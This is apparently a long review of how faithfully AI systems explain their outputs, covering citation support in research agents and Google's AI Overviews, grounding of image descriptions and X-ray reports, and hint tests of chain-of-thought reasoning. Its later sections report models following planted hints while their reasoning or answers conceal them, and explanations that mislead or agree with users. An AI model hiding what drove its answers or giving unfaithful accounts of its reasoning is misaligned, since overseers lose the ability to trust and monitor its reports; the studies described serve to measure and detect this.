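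| Model | Links that work (%) | Pages on the right topic (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the 11 frontier models, more than 94 per cent of links worked, but the cited pages supported the facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. The three open models produced valid citations for only 17 to 40 per cent of questions. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page contains the fact.

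The fact test was strict, and some of its failures may not be due to errors by the models. A statement failed if the judge was uncertain. The judge also compared each statement with one page at a time, so a statement that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. If a sentence had no citation, the software assigned it the next citation in the passage. In the council summary, the statement about traffic comes last, so it would stay uncited. If it had come before the statement about the cost, the software would have paired it with sentence 2, and the judge would have marked a correct statement as unsupported.

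In the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is less than a thousand words. The paper doesn't say how much text the judge received in the fact test. If the same limit applied, any fact that appeared only later in a page would have counted as unsupported.

These results also come from models running in the researchers' own agent, and the same models may cite differently in products. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, compared companies' products with their models accessed through a programming interface (API). About 20 per cent of the API responses had no citation, compared with 7 per cent of the product responses. GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for only half of its requests and cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Google's and Perplexity's models differed much less from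 their products.

How researchers access a system may also explain an odd result in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), where 96 per cent of Perplexity's answers had no citation, compared with 31 per cent of ChatGPT's and 16 per cent of Gemini's. In *Sources of Truth*, by contrast, Perplexity's model retrieved web pages for every request.

### Why more searching can mean less support

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls an agent could make, the share of facts supported by its cited sources fell for both models they tried. A tool call is an action such as running a search or opening a page.

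| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The fall averaged 42 percentage points, but it was 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every depth. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. That is plausible, but their scoring could also account for part of the fall. An agent that has read more pages can write more sentences that draw on several of them, and those sentences are the most likely to fail when checked against one page at a time. The results also don't include the number of statements behind each percentage, which may be small for an agent limited to two tool calls.

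In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied where reports lose the support of their sources in three open-source research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents. A searcher finds and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. For 20 research questions, Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent and compared them with what that agent had received, to separate the errors it introduced from those it inherited.

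Agents that condensed or excerpted one page at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 1 to 15 per cent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the searcher also summarised all the pages found for a query together, and 62 per cent of its sentences contained errors. These results are encouraging for the council summary, which has a single short source, but less so for reports based on dozens of pages.

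A sentence can also lose its citation before it reaches the final report. In AI-Q, 85 per cent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a citation or using a note that had none. This breakdown of errors is approximate because the automatic judge agreed exactly with human labels on 76 per cent of 50 test sentences. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it excerpts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes raised recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7.

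### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

The error about the two bridges combines real pieces of the report into a false statement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this kind of mistake is also common in scientific papers written by AI agents. In the benchmark they used, nine agents each ran experiments on 15 open research problems and wrote up the results. A language model judged the integrity of the 135 papers and passed only 21.

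To test whether such failures are fabrication, as commentators tend to describe them, the researchers checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers against the files that the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported claims used a number that was in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

Searching the source for the number is therefore a poor check. In the labelled sample, it accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. For example, if a summary of the council's report wrongly said that the second bridge would cost 2.4 million euros, a program looking for "2.4 million" would find it in sentence 2 of the report and approve the claim.

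The researchers built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files, and requires a better match than for similar numbers nearby. It certified 85 claims, and people judged 78 of them traceable to the right result. Those 85 were only about a quarter of all claims, though, and most of the rest were traceable too. A language model given the same evidence identified more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

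When the integrity audit was repeated on 30 papers with another company's model as judge, the new judge ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated answers that Google places above its search results. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of them between March and April 2026 by entering trending searches, about half of which concerned sport. They split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to compare each one with the cited pages. The pages supported 89 per cent of the claims. Seven per cent did not appear on the pages, and 4 per cent contradicted a page or had conflicting support. People checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

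In September 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions and found much worse results. Its checker, a small trained model called HallOumi, classed 47 per cent of the cited statements as supported by the cited pages. HallOumi was stricter than human raters, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57 per cent (95 per cent interval 45 to 69). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

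A further 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting these and the 12,175 cited statements that the researchers could check, 71 per cent of statements had a citation (the coverage). Multiplying this by the corrected support rate of 57 per cent gives a citation recall of about 40 per cent.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the earlier audit found fewer problems because it used simpler questions and a different judge. Their own results make the simpler questions look like a minor reason. Even on their least complex questions, HallOumi classified only 52 per cent of cited statements as supported, and a separate analysis of short questions led to the same main conclusions.

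The two audits also differ in how they matched claims to pages. Xu and colleagues gave their judge the text of every page an overview cited, apart from social media, so a fact could pass even if its citation was misplaced or missing. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it. They also divided overviews into longer statements, about 7 per overview compared with 13 for Xu and colleagues, and one unsupported detail can make a long statement fail. Their figure is closer to what a reader would find by opening the citation beside a sentence. The figure from Xu and colleagues is a better guide to how often overviews include claims that appear in none of their sources.

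Neither figure measures how often the overviews are wrong. Agnoli and colleagues graded them against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between those grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. This may be because the model answered from its training and found matching pages afterwards, but the study could not test that. Support also did not rule out harm. In 2,065 cases the physicians had named specific inaccurate or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22 per cent of the overviews made at least one.

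Overviews also lacked citations more often for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, where citations seem most useful. About 18 per cent of overviews for these questions cited nothing, compared with 6 per cent for low-risk questions.

### When the source itself is unreliable

A cited page can fully support a statement and still be a bad source. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of 168 answers that seven chatbots gave to questions about American elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48 per cent of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

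In Alaska, for example, a group called American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot could summarise either site accurately and score perfectly on recall and precision without telling the reader who was behind the site.

The rates ranged from 71 per cent for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29 per cent for Grok (7 of 24). NewsGuard built its questions around 12 partisan sites, so the rates do not apply to election questions in general. The company also has a financial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside chatbots. But a month later Huo (2026) similarly reported for NPR, in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided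 promoting them.

NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) and found that the chatbots failed less often. Chatbot failures included repeating a false story as true. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The AI answers and the search engines pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

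The two audits of AI Overviews also disagree on whether the overviews cite better sources than the top search results. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues checked individual health pages for features such as a credentialed author and disclosed funding. The pages cited in overviews did slightly worse than the top five search results on four of six criteria, and more of them came from commercial health publishers. The audits may disagree because they covered different subjects, or because one rated whole websites and the other rated single pages.

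Language models may have written some of the cited pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16 per cent of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. Even when one of these pages fully supports a statement, the reader may have only one model's output as evidence for another's.

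## Linking an image description to regions of the image

Anyone who doubts a statement in the council summary can compare it with a sentence of the report, but checking an image description such as "A man with a guitar sits on a chair next to a dog" requires looking at the picture. An explanation feature can only direct users to the right part of the picture, which doesn't help a blind user.

The patches a model receives don't correspond to objects or their parts. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) notes that one patch can hold several parts of an object, and one part can extend over several patches. It also reports that most of the information about an object is in only a few of its patches, so the area the model relies on can be much smaller than the object.

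Many descriptions also go beyond what is visible. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph with several people's captions, including "A woman has fallen on the ground in a field" and "they are having fun". The woman and the field have visible outlines, but a viewer has to infer the fun from faces, posture and setting.

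### Measuring invented objects

The best-known measure of objects that a model invents is CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the share of the objects named in a description that are not in the picture. The description of the fictional photograph names a man, a guitar, a chair and a dog:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{invented objects named}}{\text{all objects named}} = \frac{1}{4}$$

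A second version measures the share of sentences with at least one invented object, which here is 1/1. The original program recognises only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. These do not include guitars, so the program would count three objects and return 1/3. CHAIR also ignores omissions, so the description "A man" would score a perfect 0.

POPE, a test that Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The rest are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are common, or because they often appear with objects in the image. The last group is the hardest because the model may answer based on which objects usually appear together instead of what is in the image. A model can pass POPE by correctly answering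 "no" to questions about absent objects and still mention such objects when it describes the image freely.

Both measures need a list of what each picture contains, so they can compare models but cannot check the description of a new photograph for a user. They also test only whether the objects mentioned are in the picture. If the man were standing beside the chair, "sits on a chair" would be false, but neither measure would detect the error.

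### Heat maps for single words

A heat map colours each image patch according to how strongly it influenced a word. Gradient and attention methods work much as they do for text, and AtMan reduces the attention to groups of similar patches. With images, raw attention can concentrate on irrelevant patches called attention sinks.

The Token Activation Map (TAM) uses the model's internal states instead. According to *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), TAM multiplies the list of numbers that represents each patch late in the network by the list that the output layer uses for a word such as "guitar". A patch scores high if its state points towards that word. This assumes that the state at a patch still represents that part of the picture, but attention mixes information between patches. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) found in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*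 that the link between a patch's state and its part of the picture can weaken. They added a training penalty that keeps the patches of an object aligned with the word for it, which produced sharper maps on two open models. This remedy requires retraining the model.

*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) selects attention heads separately for each word. It estimates how much the word's score would fall if a head had no access to the image, and keeps the heads with the largest effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. It then makes a gradient map for each of these heads and combines the maps with a weighted median, so that one outlying head cannot dominate.

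Their maps also showed that part of an image can influence a caption before the noun that names it. In a caption about a woman who "leads a horse", the map for "a" already highlighted the horse. If models commonly work this way, a map for the word "dog" alone may miss some of what led the model to mention the dog, much as a score for "bridges" alone misses what led to "two".

Comparing patches with words is harder than comparing patches with one another. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe a model that correctly counted two dogs in a picture. When two existing methods ranked everything in the context by influence, neither put a single patch in the top ten, and punctuation and answer letters took many of the places. Yuan and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the log-probability of the answer falls when they mask all the patches (*D<sub>I</sub>*),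 all the text of the request (*D<sub>T</sub>*), or both (*D<sub>IT</sub>*). The picture's contribution is then

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the formula for the text is the same with *I* and *T* swapped. Suppose the three falls for the description of the fictional photograph were 6, 2 and 7. The picture would contribute 5.5 and the request 1.5, so the patches should get 79 per cent of the total score. Rescaling in this way brought seven patches into the top ten for the two dogs.

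The same paper shows why indirect influence matters for images. In a picture of an officer, the cap ranked 164th of 176 patches when the researchers measured its direct influence on the answer. It rose to second when they added up all the paths through intermediate words, such as "wearing" and "badge".

### Hiding whole objects

Perturbation methods hide part of the picture and observe how the output changes. Hiding squares of a grid is convenient, but one square may cover parts of different objects, such as half a guitar and part of a sleeve. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) hides whole objects instead. A separate program outlines the objects, and the model answers again with different combinations of them hidden. An object's score depends on how much hiding it changes the meaning of the answer, averaged over these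 combinations. The method needs only the model's text output, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model.

If the program hides the guitar by blanking out its exact outline, the model may still recognise it from the silhouette. Blanking out a rectangle removes the silhouette but may also cover the man's hands. As a compromise, Goldshmidt uses a rectangle but leaves neighbouring objects visible. The table gives the share of test questions for which the object asked about scored highest.

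| What the program hides | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Rectangle | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Rectangle sparing neighbours | 60.6 | 67.5 |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre scored 37.5 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the questions and named the right object for each, so the test shows whether the method finds the object needed to answer a question, which is not always the one the model used. The method can only hide objects that the outlining program finds, so if a description mentions a dog that isn't in the image, there is no dog to hide.

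Cafagna and colleagues form regions by grouping parts of the picture to which the describing model's own visual network responds similarly. They asked 14 AI researchers to rate explanations for 40 images on a scale where 1 is best. The researchers rated explanations based on these regions as more detailed than those based on squares (2.18 against 2.46) but no more complete (2.50 against 2.48), and they agreed little with one another. For about a tenth of the images, the two methods gave noticeably different explanations of the same answer, which a user who saw only one explanation could not know.

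*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, a method that looks for a small set of regions that is both sufficient and necessary for the model to generate a word. EAGLE adds one region at a time, picking the one that most raises the word's probability when only the selected regions are visible and most lowers it when only those regions are hidden. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 rounds of testing, or about seven minutes per explanation on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with five seconds for TAM. But the peak of EAGLE's map fell inside the box around the right object for 78 per cent of words, compared with 54 per cent for TAM.

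EAGLE also shows whether a word depends on the image. If the probability of "dog" stays the same however much of the image is visible, the word comes from the preceding text and the model's training. If the probability jumps when a certain region appears, that region may have prompted the word. In one case, a model mentioned a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard. By hiding at most a tenth of the regions, the researchers corrected about twice as many such errors as with the best earlier method. However, they already knew which answers were wrong and searched for regions that made the right answer less likely. A user who doesn't know that an answer is wrong can't search this way.

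Image generation reverses image description, taking words as input and producing a picture. Many generators use attention between prompt words and patches of the developing picture, and a map of this attention can show where "snow" took effect or be used to confine an edit to one area. Dehghani instead deletes words from an editing instruction and compares the resulting pictures. With the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", edits had snow only when the word "snowing" remained. This method scores each word's effect on the whole picture but does not link the word to a region.

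### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

One basic check of a heat map is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. If it stays much the same, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. Some older gradient methods fail this check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

As with text, the usual test of faithfulness is deletion, in which a program hides the highest-scoring patches first and records how quickly the word becomes less likely. Another test, insertion, starts from a blurred or empty picture and restores the highest-scoring patches first. On these two tests, WISH beat both TAM and another recent method in 40 of 48 comparisons across six models. The older methods ranked differently from model to model, so a good result on one model is a poor reason to trust the same kind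 of map on another. On one set of photographs, for example, TAM came second of seven in the deletion test for Qwen3-VL and last for GLM-4.6V, behind even raw attention.

Deletion tests also have a weakness, because pictures with black squares in them are unlike the model's training images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect on a classifier of breast scans. When they hid patches behind extreme black, the gradient method Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and hiding patches in random order scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they blocked attention to the patches instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, so the same maps that had looked barely better than random now looked clearly informative. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time and did not generate text, but the problem comes from the test, so it would affect descriptions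 too.

Editing the object out is a more natural alternative. *V-SEAM* (2025) does this so that the rest of the scene stays coherent and a picture without a sandwich still looks like a photograph. For the fictional photograph, an editing program could replace the guitar with plausible background. If the model still wrote "guitar", the man's pose or the setting would be enough to produce the word.

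Another approach is to change the attention itself. *TAB* (2024) tried this on a model that describes the differences between two pictures, and found that editing an ordinary attention layer did not change the description in the expected way. The paper suggests that information may have reached the output by other routes. When the information had to pass through a layer with a single attention head, users could correct the description by editing that layer's attention map. However, the developer has to build the model around this layer.

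### Points and boxes

Visual grounding links a phrase in the description to a point, box or outline in the image. It usually requires training, because the model has to learn to include locations in its output.

In *Kosmos-2*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and added a token for each of the 1,024 cells to the model's vocabulary. After a phrase such as "a guitar", the model writes the tokens for the cells at the top left and bottom right of the box around that object. Since the model processes pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, each cell is 7 pixels wide. Another program drew the 137 million boxes on the 91 million pictures in the training data.

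The standard score for a box is intersection over union, the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are shifted sideways by 50, they share 5,000 pixels:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{5{,}000}{10{,}000 + 10{,}000 - 5{,}000} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A predicted box normally counts as correct if the area it shares with the reference box is more than half the total area the two cover, so a box 100 pixels wide can be up to 33 pixels too far to one side and still pass. By this rule, Kosmos-2 correctly located 79 per cent of the phrases in one set of captions without training on that set. It did worse on short expressions that people had written to single out one object among several, locating 52 per cent on the main validation set. Heat maps score lower on overlap because they are not built to match outlines. Maps from WISH,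 the best method in its comparison, had an average overlap of 0.30 with the outlines of named objects when applied to Qwen3-VL.

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) introduced Molmo, a model that writes points in an image as ordinary numbers in its text. Its successors use up to eight tokens for the digits and spaces of each point, and the model has to learn a coordinate system. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numbers with a choice among patches of the image. The model writes a special token, and software compares the token's internal state with that of every patch and selects the closest match. Two more tokens select a spot within the patch, with a precision of about 5 pixels.

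The new model had the highest average score across five categories on the PointBench test in March 2026. This comparison predates the largest companies' current flagship models.

| | Spatial relations | Reasoning | Counting | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6 | 87.8 | 95.6 | 89.1 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 68.7 |
| Molmo-72B | 70.3 | 69.4 | 54.6 | 63.8 |
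| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 62.8 |

### What a box can explain

In Kosmos-2's format, a box comes after the phrase it locates, as a citation number comes after a finished statement, so the box cannot have influenced the phrase. Once the model has written "a dog", it has to produce a location next, whether or not the image contains a dog.

The usual scores do not measure whether a model draws boxes for invented objects, because the phrases in those tests refer to something in the picture. A model could score 100 per cent and still draw a box for every object it invents. Clark and colleagues encountered a related fault during development. Once their model began to point, it had to select a patch even if none matched well, and it sometimes produced far too many points. They added a "no more points" option that the model can select instead of a patch. This could let a model decline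 to point at an invented object, though their results don't show how often it would.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct check. The researchers removed one object from each photograph, filled the gap with background, and tested whether the model still located the missing object from its surroundings. They excluded the cases where it did, because these would undermine their analysis. A provider could use the same procedure to find out how much its boxes depend on context.

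An unfaithful box, like an unfaithful citation, can still be useful. If the model labels a box "dog" and the box contains only bare floor, a sighted user can catch the error more easily than by searching a crowded photograph for a dog. But a hurried user may accept a box around something that resembles a dog, such as a dark bag.

Some parts of a description have no box. If a description says a man is sitting on a chair, boxes around the man and the chair show that both exist, but the user has to judge whether he is sitting on it. Moods and purposes are even harder to link to a region. Peng and colleagues removed abstract nouns such as "love" and "freedom" from the training data because a detector could hardly recognise them. Counts are easier to support because a model can mark every item with a point and the user can count the points. If a description leaves out an important object, there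 is no phrase to attach a box to.

### Cropping and zooming while reasoning

Some models inspect an image in several steps. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and software crops and enlarges that region and adds it to the context as new patches before the model continues. Other systems draw lines or marks on the image. If the product displays these intermediate images, the user can see what the model inspected.

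A crop is more likely than a box to have influenced the answer, because the model receives the crop before writing the answer, but it may still make no difference. In one example from *LookWise* (2026), cropping the area around a drink added no new information and left the answer unchanged. In another, the question was which action a road sign prohibited. The crop showed the words "SLOW DOWN", and the model answered "slow down" instead of "speeding", so the user would see a relevant crop next to a wrong answer. *LookWise* therefore crops only when the model's initial confidence is low, since extra detail helps most then.

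The crop may also misrepresent where the model's attention was. *ConFoThinking* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose the wrong region and answered incorrectly. In the layers that combine picture and text, the model's attention still favoured the correct region. But the model produces the coordinates in later layers, where its attention had moved away from that region.

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that four models paid more than average attention to the region containing the answer in most of their layers, and did so about as strongly when they answered incorrectly. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that all the models it tested paid little attention to the relevant region, and that reducing this attention further lowered accuracy. The findings are compatible because a small region can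 get more than its share of attention and still get little in total. A well-placed crop therefore shows a user that the model looked in the right place, but not that it correctly read what was there. A developer could test whether a crop mattered by swapping it for another part of the image and checking whether the answer changes.

### Chest X-rays

These methods are hardest to apply in radiology. The signs of disease can be faint, and an untrained person cannot check a statement by looking at the marked region. Much of a report also consists of statements that something is absent, such as "no fluid around the lungs", which have no region to mark.

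Microsoft's MAIRA-2, from 2024, writes grounded reports, which are lists of sentences about a chest X-ray. Each sentence describes at most one finding, and the model adds boxes to those whose finding has a location. Its developers evaluate the wording and the boxes separately, which matters because a box in the right place can accompany a wrong diagnosis. A language model checks whether each sentence follows from a radiologist's report of the same image, and software compares the boxes for the sentences that pass.

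Agreement with a radiologist's box does not show that the model used that area. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this for heat maps in *Attention Without Grounding*. They asked three versions of Google's MedGemma and two other generative models whether a finding was present in an X-ray. They compared the heat maps with areas that radiologists had marked, then hid small squares of the X-ray one at a time to see which ones changed the answer.

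None of the models had an attention map that tracked which parts of the image it used. In the original MedGemma, attention coverage was 3.7 per cent for the radiologists' boxes and 5.2 per cent for random boxes elsewhere in the image. The correlation between the attention map and the effect of hiding squares of the image was slightly negative, at −0.10 for MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99 per cent of the time, so the X-ray had almost no influence to explain. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were about 0.06, still far too weak to rely on.

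Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the failure is specific to the generative models' heat maps, because two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same tests. The evidence against those heat maps is strong, but there is weaker evidence that classifiers do much better. One classifier's map had 20.9 per cent of its weight inside the outlines that radiologists had drawn, and MedGemma's best figure was 21.4 per cent. The classifier's map did beat shuffled maps, but so did some of MedGemma's, in places by a wider margin.

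The researchers tested a specialist model, CheXagent, differently because it does not expose the attention values needed to make a map. They hid the area that a radiologist had marked and compared the effect with hiding a random area of the same size. On one set of X-rays, hiding the marked area weakened the model's answer much more. On another, there was no clear difference. The same test would work for the boxes in a grounded report. If hiding the boxed area leaves the sentence as likely as before, the model did not need that area to write the sentence, though the box may still show a doctor where to look.

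## Reasons and confidence stated by the model

Unlike a citation or a box, reasons and confidence levels give the user nothing to check outside the model's own text. An assistant may give reasons when a user asks "Why did you write that?", or show reasoning text before its answer. It may show confidence with coloured words, a percentage, or a measure of how closely repeated answers agree.

### Reasons given after the answer

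When a user asks why the council summary mentions two bridges, the model generates a reply token by token from the report, the summary and the question, just as it generated the summary. This process does not ensure that the reply matches the computation that produced "two". The model might write that sentence 1 reports the approval, which sounds reasonable but does not explain why it wrote "two". It might also write that it wrongly combined sentences 1 and 4. That is probably true, but anyone could work it out by comparing the two texts, so it would not show that the model can report on its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations can vary between runs on identical input, and that a tendency to agree with the user can make them misleading.

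A good explanation should at least help someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its verdict. Other models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

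$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain from an explanation is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 70 to 80 per cent is a gain of 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent. The models' gains were between 11 and 37 per cent, so the explanations carried information. But 5 to 15 per cent of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it should avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

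Models' own explanations also helped more than those written by stronger models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such sign. They collected examples of odd behaviour from realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short function returns. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. They then trained two small models to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model's predictions about itself were only as accurate as the other model's predictions about it.

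The difference may come from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a few features, where naming the decisive one helps a lot. In ordinary conversations, the cause can be an incidental choice of words. A misread council report seems closer to these conversations, where the evidence for trusting a model's account of itself is weaker.

### Reasoning shown before the answer

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some assistants display this reasoning or a model-written summary of it. The reasoning is in the context when the model writes its answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. It can still omit factors that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

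Researchers usually test displayed reasoning by planting a hint in the input. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed models even when their reasoning never mentioned the hints. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

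Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest (35.5 per cent) for the hint that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and highest (79.4 per cent) for the hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

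These figures are not good evidence that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one, but Young attributes the difference partly to the newer test's more explicit hints and more lenient judge. A second automatic method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7 per cent.

The answers reveal much less than the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the reasoning and the answers for words related to that hint.

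| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. The word lists used to detect mentions included ordinary terms such as "source" and "evaluation", so some matches may be accidental. Even so, someone who sees only the answer would usually not know that a hint was involved. On medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that misleading hints led three commercial assistants to the wrong answer in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

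### When a task needs written reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that hint tests are too strict. Reasoning text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a line of prose, so in their view it can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Many reasoning texts that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a misrepresentation, but omissions still matter to someone tracing an error, because the omitted part may be its cause.

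In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a stronger case for reading a model's reasoning. Its researchers note that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. They built 131 clues, some of them hard to decipher. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta; the model had to solve the puzzle and add 4 to the solution. The clues accompanied mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that it had almost certainly used the clue.

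The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have deciphered the clue without written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue in only three of them. Models often did not say explicitly that they were using a clue, but their reasoning showed the steps. Another model that saw the reasoning but not the clue detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, which may have made the models more likely to reveal that they were using them.

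This is only modest reassurance for the council summary. Confusing sentences 1 and 4 takes no more work than following a simple hint, so the model might just state in its reasoning that the council approved two repairs. If a user asked for the total cost of thirty projects, the model would probably have to write out the figures, and the user could check them.

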